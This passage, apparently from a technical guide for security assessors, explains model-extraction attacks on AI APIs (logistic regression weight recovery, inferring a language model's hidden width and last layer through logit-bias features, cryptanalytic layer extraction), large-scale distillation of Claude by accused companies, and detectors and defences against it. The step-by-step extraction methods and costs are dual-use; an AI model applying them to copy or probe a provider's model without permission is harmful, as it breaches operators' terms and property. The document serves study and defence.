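Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, as Lowd and Meek's spam filters do, and converts it into a probability $p$. Undoing the conversion gives a linear equation:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ lists the $d$ features, $w$ lists their weights and $b$ is the constant. The left side, called the log-odds, can be calculated from the score alone. There are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries with exact scores determine them all, provided that no query's equation follows from the others.

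Suppose a spam filter has two features, the number of times a message contains "free" and the number of times it contains "meeting". Three queries are enough:

| Message | Features | Spam probability | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $b = -1$ |
| free | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 = 1 - (-1) = 2$ |
| meeting | (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 = -2 - (-1) = -1$ |

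A fourth query can check the answer. "Free free meeting" should have log-odds of $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$, or a probability of 0.881. If the filter returns something else, it isn't a logistic regression on these two counts.

Tramèr and colleagues recovered two-label models trained on public datasets using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The recovered models gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. The researchers also trained a model on Amazon's machine learning service to recognise handwritten digits, then recovered it through the service's public interface. The model had ten labels and 64 features, which makes $10 \times 65 = 650$ unknowns. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07.

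Networks with a hidden layer also give equations, but these are nonlinear, and the attacker has to solve them approximately by training. For networks with 20 hidden neurons, the attack used an average of 5,410 queries to recover models that matched the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs.

None of these targets classified text. Someone attacking a text filter would first have to find out how it turns words into features, such as whether it ignores rare words. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to be easy but did not try it.

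A newer text classifier can have the same weakness if the operator takes a public language model, leaves its weights unchanged and trains only a final layer on private labels. The attacker can then download the public model and compute the features of any text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 attack that recovered a private final layer in this situation. If the public model turns each text into 768 numbers, a two-label final layer has 769 unknowns. An assessor can test for the weakness by collecting scores for a few thousand texts, fitting a final layer to most of them and predicting the scores of the rest. If the predictions are right to the last decimal place, an outsider can compute the classifier's scores without querying it. If the operator retrained the whole model, the predictions will be visibly wrong because the public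 model's features no longer match the classifier's.

### Rounded scores and labels alone

Rounding the scores makes the equations slightly wrong. In the two-word filter, two decimal places still give almost the right weights, but one does not:

| Decimal places | Scores returned | $b$ | Weight of "free" | Weight of "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.269, 0.731, 0.119 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
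| 2 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 | −0.99 | 1.99 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.85 | 1.69 | −1.35 |

The errors in the last row are large enough to change decisions. The real filter gives a message that contains each word twice a spam probability of 0.73, while the recovered filter gives it 0.46.

Rounding hides the most information from an attacker when the model is confident. With two decimals, a score of 0.50 fixes the log-odds to within ±0.02, while a score of 0.99 leaves them anywhere between 4.18 and 5.29. The attacker can therefore choose messages that score near 0.5, or send extra queries so that the rounding errors average out. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack on models with several labels. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels.

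A label chosen from $K$ options carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation*. A spam filter's label therefore carries at most one bit, whereas Amazon's scores had 16 significant digits. Labels also can't reveal the scale of the weights. In the two-word filter, for example, doubling the two weights and the constant would leave every label unchanged.

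To find the ratios between the weights, the attacker looks for inputs on the border between the labels. In the two-word filter, 100 copies of "free" balance 199 copies of "meeting", so one weight must be about twice the other. Finding each border point takes a series of queries, which is why labels cost so much more than scores:

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
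| Logistic regression, two labels | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several labels | 260 | 26,000 |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (99.2% agreement) |

These are averages from Tramèr and colleagues. The label-only attack on two-label models is Lowd and Meek's border search, and the other two label-only attacks train a copy of the model. Hiding the scores made the logistic regressions 50 to 100 times more expensive to recover, but the original cost was very low. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 2,050 queries cost about a dollar.

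### The hidden width of a language model

A language model has far too many weights for this kind of equation solving, but its last step is linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden vector of $h$ numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to produce the tokens' raw scores, or logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 hidden numbers.

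Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, and send it three prompts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 3 & 7 \\ 3 & 4 & 11 \\ 1 & -2 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 3 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column on the left holds the four logits for one prompt. The attacker sees only these logits. The third column equals the first plus twice the second. Any column the attacker adds with a new prompt will also be a combination of the first two, because the model computes every column from only two hidden numbers. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. The rank here is 2, which is the width of the hidden vector.

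The rank can't exceed $h$, and it equals $h$ if the attacker sends enough varied prompts and $W$ has no redundant columns. Real outputs contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop. This gave the hidden width to within one on five of six open models, including the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

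The rank also can't exceed the number of scores in each response, so a spam filter that returns two probabilities reveals nothing about its hidden width this way, even if a large language model produces them. The attack becomes possible when the operator lets customers obtain scores for thousands of tokens.

### The last layer of OpenAI's models

No production service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. A large bias $B$ pushes any token $i$ into the top five. Comparing it with the token $R$ that was likeliest without the bias gives

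$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

where $z$ stands for the original logits and $y$ for the returned log-probabilities. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both tokens, so that amount cancels. One query covers four tokens plus the reference, and a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker learns only differences from $z_R$, but these are still a fixed matrix times the hidden vector, so the rank argument still holds.

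With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked them not to publish two.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
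| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer itself only for ada and babbage, and their result has an ambiguity that more queries can't remove. In the toy model, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first hidden number leaves every logit the same. More generally, the attack recovers $W \cdot G$ for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. After the researchers corrected for $G$ using the true weights, the recovered weights were off by less than 0.0007 on average.

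*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that narrows the ambiguity. Many models normalise their hidden vectors to nearly the same length, so the vectors lie close to a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid recovers the stretching. However, a general ellipsoid in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million unknown coefficients, so a direct fit would need about that many full responses.

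Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full responses from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took the model's true width to be 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty responses can only raise the rank. About 504 faulty responses would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. But OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two (babbage-002's width is 1,536), so the measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than a width of 4,096.

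Recovering the last layer perfectly still reveals only a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this layer has $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer.

### Withholding probabilities

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The simplest defense is to remove the bias feature, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use and still stop the attack. An operator could also offer both biases and log-probabilities, but never in the same query.

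Hiding the log-probabilities while keeping the bias doesn't prevent the attack, but it increases the number of queries needed. The attacker can increase a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then use that bias to work out the token's logit relative to the others. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 370,000 queries per prompt instead of 25,000.

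The number of queries needed for a full response falls again once somebody has collected enough full responses to describe all possible outputs. If the hidden width is 4,096, the logits of 4,096 tokens then determine all the others. At 3.7 queries per logit, a full response would take about 15,000 queries if the API hides log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimated about 800 queries for an API that returns the top five log-probabilities. The initial collection needs to be done only once, and anyone could publish the result. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full responses from an API that lacked a bias feature, though Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits.

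An assessor should therefore list what the client's interface currently returns and which settings a customer can change. The prices above are for APIs in early 2024.

### Deeper layers

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before the last one in a language model, because those layers are not linear. Researchers have recovered every layer of much smaller networks, mostly ones built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes a positive input on unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. The network's output therefore follows straight segments as the input changes, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker with precise scores can find these points, calculate each neuron's weights from the change in slope, and work through the network layer by layer.

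*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that earlier researchers extracted a ReLU network of 1.2 million parameters. But according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), which extended the method to deeper networks, the step that finds each neuron's weights up to a scaling factor had previously worked only on networks of at most three layers.

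Rounding the scores hides the small differences that the original version of this attack relied on. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) nevertheless concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent recovery, because attacks now exist that need only labels. Such an attack follows the border between two labels and looks for bends in it instead of in the scores.

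*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes an attack that recovered image classifiers from their output labels alone. The classifiers were trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, with about 14,000 parameters in total. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. It took about 5 billion queries for the four-layer networks and 106 billion for the six-layer ones. At 1,000 queries per second, the first would take two months and the second more than three years.

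The recovered networks agreed with the originals on at least 98.4% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than images. Close agreement also can't prove that an attacker has found the right weights. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, one version of a label-based reconstruction still agreed closely with the original after getting more of the neurons' signs wrong.

Depth is another obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the label-only attack until the attacker recovers its weights. Finding inputs that switch such a neuron off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, although the paper gives a way to recover some of the missing weights from later layers. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports label-only experiments,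 including some on LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered one complete block of a transformer, the design behind current language models. The block had up to 1.05 million parameters, and the attack took fewer than half a million queries. The recovered block's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8%, even when the original used a coarse 16-bit number format. Language models stack dozens of such blocks. Zheng and colleagues cite a parallel attack that recovers several at once, but only in small synthetic models and with very precise outputs.

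The attack by Zheng and colleagues also needs access that no ordinary customer has, because it involves feeding the block arbitrary vectors and reading its full output vector. A customer of a text service can send only tokens, each of which the model converts to a fixed vector, and sees at most some of the token probabilities computed after the last layer.

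## Large-scale distillation of language models and its detection

A company can copy abilities from another company's language model without recovering any of its weights. In distillation through an API, it sends the target model many prompts and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The process is the same as for copying a spam filter, but the answers are long texts and the company usually wants particular skills, such as programming.

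A spam filter returns a single label, but an answer to a programming question may be 2,000 tokens long, and the student learns to predict each of them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives the next token. The student therefore learns from the steps of a solution as well as its result. Only the text is needed, so an operator can't prevent distillation by withholding token probabilities.

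Fidelity is hard to define for such a student. Two correct programs may share almost no lines, and the target may produce a different one each time. Developers instead measure the student's score on a benchmark for the skill they want, but no single test set shows when the copying has succeeded.

A distiller can also use the target without training the student to imitate its text. The student writes several answers to a problem, the target grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the ones graded highest. The target can also write practice problems or clean up training data.

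### How much ability transfers

Gudibande and colleagues published an early, sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, in 2023. According to reading notes by ziyunli in *AI-assisted annotations*, they warned that student models copy a stronger model's style without acquiring its ability, and barely close the gap on tasks unlike those they trained on. Such a student can sound as competent as its teacher while getting the answers wrong.

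Later results are more favourable to distillation, at least for single skills. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and students can train on that text too. Anthropic tested how much this helps, using its language model Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries of the reasoning.

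The full reasoning thus added 8.6 percentage points, or 43 problems. The total effect of distillation is unknown because the published comparison omits the student's score before training on Claude's answers. The summaries added almost nothing if the student already scored 70%, but more than doubled its score if it started at 30%.

ziyunli also describes a 2025 result by Li and colleagues. Students that trained on reasoning with wrong intermediate steps did only about 3% worse than students that trained on correct reasoning, provided that the steps kept their logical order. This may partly reconcile the newer results with the 2023 warning. The student still copies a form, but working step by step is a form that helps it solve problems.

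Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) note in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that earlier researchers obtained substantial gains by distilling a single skill, such as mathematical reasoning or programming. Copying a model's general ability to follow instructions takes prompts from many more fields, and so far more queries.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it considered the accounts a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. Anthropic said all three campaigns targeted Claude's strongest skills: multi-step reasoning, programming and using software tools.

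Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers and covers more companies. The figure for Alibaba in the table comes from a news story about that report, published on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
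| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The totals cover such different periods that they don't give a useful ranking. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's 250,000, although Moonshot's total is nearly twice as large.

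The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers and kept the answers for training. Some of those requests contained working passwords and police data. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its customers' saved conversations instead of forwarding live ones.

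The figures for Alibaba changed over the summer. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes an earlier accusation by Anthropic of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The September story gives 151 million exchanges and more than 3,500 accounts from May to July. The exchange counts are compatible. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell within the second period, the remaining 122 million would average 2.2 million a day from June 6 to the end of July, below the reported peak of nearly 3 million. The drop in accounts is harder to explain. The 3,500 may be the number active at the peak, or the two counts may cover different operations.

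In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) issued in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the Chinese government likely knew. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

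### What outsiders can check

The accusers hold almost all the evidence for these campaigns. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies in the industry confirmed some of the findings. It matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product roadmap. Outsiders can read the profiles and the roadmap, but not Anthropic's metadata or traffic records.

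The accusation also has two parts that need different evidence. Account records can show who used Claude without permission, but the provider usually has to infer from the prompts whether the answers were used in a training run. SenseTime is an exception, if Anthropic is right that the company used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor the training.

The agencies' advisory lists the models that each company allegedly distilled, and some entries don't fit. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 appeared in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models and got the period wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI's public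 release. These entries are a reason not to treat the lists as precise, but they don't refute the main accusation.

China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The article includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Xiaomi.

Others object that distillation is common practice. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that it is "not inherently nefarious". Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Anthropic and the three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the fraudulent accounts, the scale and the breach of terms. Newswav's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI* mentions another complaint, that AI companies trained their own models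 on data they may not have properly paid for. This affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether the campaigns took place.

How much the campaigns helped is harder to determine. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect many answers and gain little from them. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the distilled data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it cites the campaigns as an argument for export controls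 on advanced chips.

### Finding a campaign in ordinary traffic

A single distillation prompt looks like any other. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, a request many real analysts might make. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each account may still send an ordinary number of requests. Xiaomi's alleged campaign averaged about 13 per account per day, fewer than many programmers send.

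A detector therefore has to judge a group of queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare the mix of subjects in recent traffic with the mix in past traffic that the provider believes to be legitimate. Their method has four steps:

1. **Turn queries into vectors.** A small public language model represents each query as a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar vectors.
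2. **Set a threshold.** The detector draws 1,000 pairs of random batches from the legitimate traffic and measures how much the two batches in each pair differ. The threshold is the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceed.
3. **Measure new traffic.** It collects 1,500 new queries, called a window, compares them with 20 legitimate batches of the same size and averages the differences.
4. **Raise an alarm** if the average exceeds the threshold.

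The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x, y)$ be a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a legitimate batch $X$ and a new window $Y$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(x, x') + \operatorname{avg} k(y, y') - 2 \operatorname{avg} k(x, y).$$

The first average covers pairs of different queries within $X$, the second covers pairs of different queries within $Y$, and the third covers pairs with one query from each set. If both sets contain the same kinds of query, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The result rises if the new queries resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones.

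Suppose that legitimate traffic is 50% programming, 30% writing and 20% medicine, and that $k$ is 1 for two queries on the same subject and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the shares. A window that contains only medical queries from a distiller scores

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.98.$$

If the distiller sends only 10% of the window, the shares become 45%, 27% and 28%, and the score is $0.05^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.0098$, a hundred times smaller. In general, if $P$ is the legitimate traffic, $Q$ is the distiller's, and the distiller sends a share $\rho$ of the window,

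$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\ (1-\rho)P + \rho Q\big) = \rho^2\, \mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q).$$

Halving the distiller's share cuts the signal to a quarter. At a share of 5%, the score in the example is 0.00245, while chance alone produces differences of around 0.001 between two legitimate windows of 1,500 queries.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and legitimate traffic. The table compares it with two older approaches. The Mahalanobis method scores how unusual each query is by itself, and PRADA looks for unusual patterns in the distances between queries.

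| Distiller's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method detects more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flags one in seven legitimate windows. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false alarm rate.

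MMD's own false-alarm rate of 0.3% is surprisingly low for a threshold that 5% of legitimate pairs exceed, probably because the averaging in step 3 makes a new window's score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. The rate comes from 2,100 legitimate windows, so it represents about six false alarms. Many of these windows must also share queries. One dataset contains about 67,000 film review sentences, and the researchers set aside a fifth of its queries for testing, far fewer than the 75,000 needed for 50 windows with no queries in common.

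A false-alarm rate of 0.3% could still mean a lot of work. A service with 15 million queries a day, split into 10,000 windows of 1,500, would get about 30 false alarms daily. If each window mixes many users' queries, an analyst would have to find out which accounts, if any, are responsible for each alarm.

The rate would probably be higher in practice. Liu and colleagues drew legitimate queries from public datasets, such as film reviews or questions about encyclopedia articles, and kept the mix the same throughout each test. Real traffic changes when exams approach or a large customer starts a new project, and the detector can't distinguish a harmless change of subject from an attack. The attack queries also came from published research, including Krishna and colleagues' Wikipedia text. Forwarded customer requests, which Anthropic says it found, would look much more like ordinary traffic.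 Providers therefore also need account information. Anthropic cites synchronised timing and shared payment methods as signs of DeepSeek's campaign.

### Honeypots and shared randomness

A provider that suspects a user of distillation can make its answers less useful for training instead of blocking the user. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. That would reduce the value of the stolen data, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get altered answers without knowing it.

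In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) propose a gentler version that adds true but useless information. For each field they protected, they built a network of 1,500 topics, such as humoral pathology, the obsolete theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. When a session looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its answer. A distiller whose software picks its next questions from previous answers may then ask about that topic. The reply mentions further topics from the network, and the distiller uses more and more of the query budget on facts that don't help the student.

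The service flags suspicious sessions based on the length of each question, words such as "explain" and "define", and the number of questions the user has asked. With Dai and Dong's settings, a question of at least eight tokens that fully triggers the keyword signal scores 0.50 before the question count is added, and the threshold is 0.60. The count adds the missing 0.10 after one seventh of the assumed query budget, or about 143 questions for a budget of 1,000. A medical student preparing for an exam could easily ask that many. The student would still get correct answers, but each would end with an irrelevant sentence.

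Dai and Dong tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries. They report that it reduced the copy's agreement with the target by 6.2% on average, without making the service less accurate for legitimate users. The effect is modest even if that figure means percentage points. The method also depends on distillers choosing questions based on earlier answers, so it should do little against a company that prepares millions of programming tasks in advance.

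A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the service normally makes these random choices afresh for every request. Under Diao and colleagues' *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, the service instead derives them from the prompt's subject and the number of times the account has asked about that subject. A single user could not notice the change, but two accounts that send the same prompt as their third request on a subject get the same answer.

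Suppose 100 accounts each send the same prompt ten times. A distiller who controls them all would normally collect 1,000 independent answers, but with this method they get ten answers, each repeated 100 times. Each account still receives ten independent answers from the model's usual range.

Diao and colleagues analyse the effect on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. In the simplest case, where $K$ accounts send $T$ requests each and the prompt plays no role, the upper limit on this gap shrinks in proportion to

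$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}} \ \text{ with ordinary sampling, and } \ \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \ \text{ with shared randomness.}$$

Extra accounts then add nothing, and with 100 accounts the limit is ten times what it would otherwise be. For real prompts, the loss depends on how many different questions the task involves, because the method makes only the answers to similar prompts depend on one another. Diao and colleagues report that students distilled from a large Qwen model became less accurate at mathematics and programming.

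### Anthropic's reported reduction of 90% to 99%

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. In a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company specified that the figure refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". It therefore covers Claude's written reasoning but not its final answers, and it doesn't measure how much weaker the resulting student models are.

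At the 90% end of the range, distillers still get a tenth of what they got before, ten times as much as at 99%. Losing the reasoning also doesn't remove most of a student's ability, at least on the one benchmark that Anthropic has reported, where the student trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the problems.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers extracted 1,000 units of reasoning before the defences were introduced, and Anthropic detected 900 of them. If the defences cut the detected extraction by 99% and left the rest unchanged, 109 units would remain, of which Anthropic would detect 9. Anthropic would measure a 99% reduction, but the true reduction would be about 89%.

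许 describes three layers of defence. First, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on, at least with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Second, a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Third, accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours into an attack.

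Some legitimate developers have to update their software, and the classifier blocks a small share of harmless requests, which customers still pay for. If the 0.1% rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends a million harmless requests a month could pay for up to 1,000 blocked ones. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

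### What an assessor can test

An assessor who works for the provider can measure how much a student model gains from the service. The assessor chooses a skill, collects a fixed number of answers from the service, trains a public model on them and tests it on problems that were not among the prompts. The test needs two controls: the same public model before training, and the same model trained on answers from a freely available model. If the scores are 40% before training, 52% with the freely available model's answers and 55% with the provider's, the service contributed 3 percentage points beyond what a distiller could have gained from the freely available model. Repeating the test with different numbers of answers shows how quickly the gain grows, and repeating it with summaries in place of full reasoning shows how hiding the reasoning affects the gain.

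The assessor can also measure some of the harm to ordinary customers by sending realistic bulk requests, such as summarising 10,000 contracts for a law firm, and counting how many the service blocks, slows down or charges for without answering. The assessor needs the provider's agreement, because this traffic is repetitive enough to look like distillation.

The same resemblance can distort other tests of the service. If the provider alters its answers to suspected distillers, the assessor may be measuring the altered service without realising it. If the provider uses shared randomness, answers collected through several accounts aren't independent, and a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too small. The assessor should ask the provider about both practices before the test.

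Only the provider can investigate whether a detector can find a real campaign, because the signs are spread over many accounts, payment records and network addresses. The assessor can help by designing a blind trial, in which a few of the provider's staff add a known amount of simulated distillation traffic to the logs without telling the team that runs the detector. The assessor then compares the alarms with the added traffic. This gives a detection rate for the simulated traffic and a number of alarms to investigate, but not the share of real campaigns that the provider has missed.

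## What a given number of queries can show

One valid adversarial text proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed search does not prove that it has none. The number of queries in a failed search can still support some conclusions, depending on how the assessor chose the inputs.

An attack can succeed by chance rather than because of its edits, since a language model's output is often partly random. Suppose a comment filter lets a certain unaltered insult through once in every 200 attempts on average. An attack that tries 200 useless edits then has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed, because $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$. To rule this out, the assessor can send the original and the altered text many times each and compare the error rates.

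*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated queries produce rare outputs. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

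### Clean random samples

Random sampling can put an upper limit on how often a model fails. If the model fails on a share $p$ of messages, $n$ independent draws all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean draws | Upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, $3/n$ |
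|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

If 3,000 draws produce no failures, they support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that an exact formula is more flexible than the $3/n$ shortcut because it works for other confidence levels. At 99%, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, the limit becomes about $4.6/n$, and the same claim requires about 4,600 draws without a failure.

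The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular model fails less than 0.1% of the time. If an assessor tested many models with a true failure rate of 0.1%, about one in twenty would show no failures in 3,000 queries.

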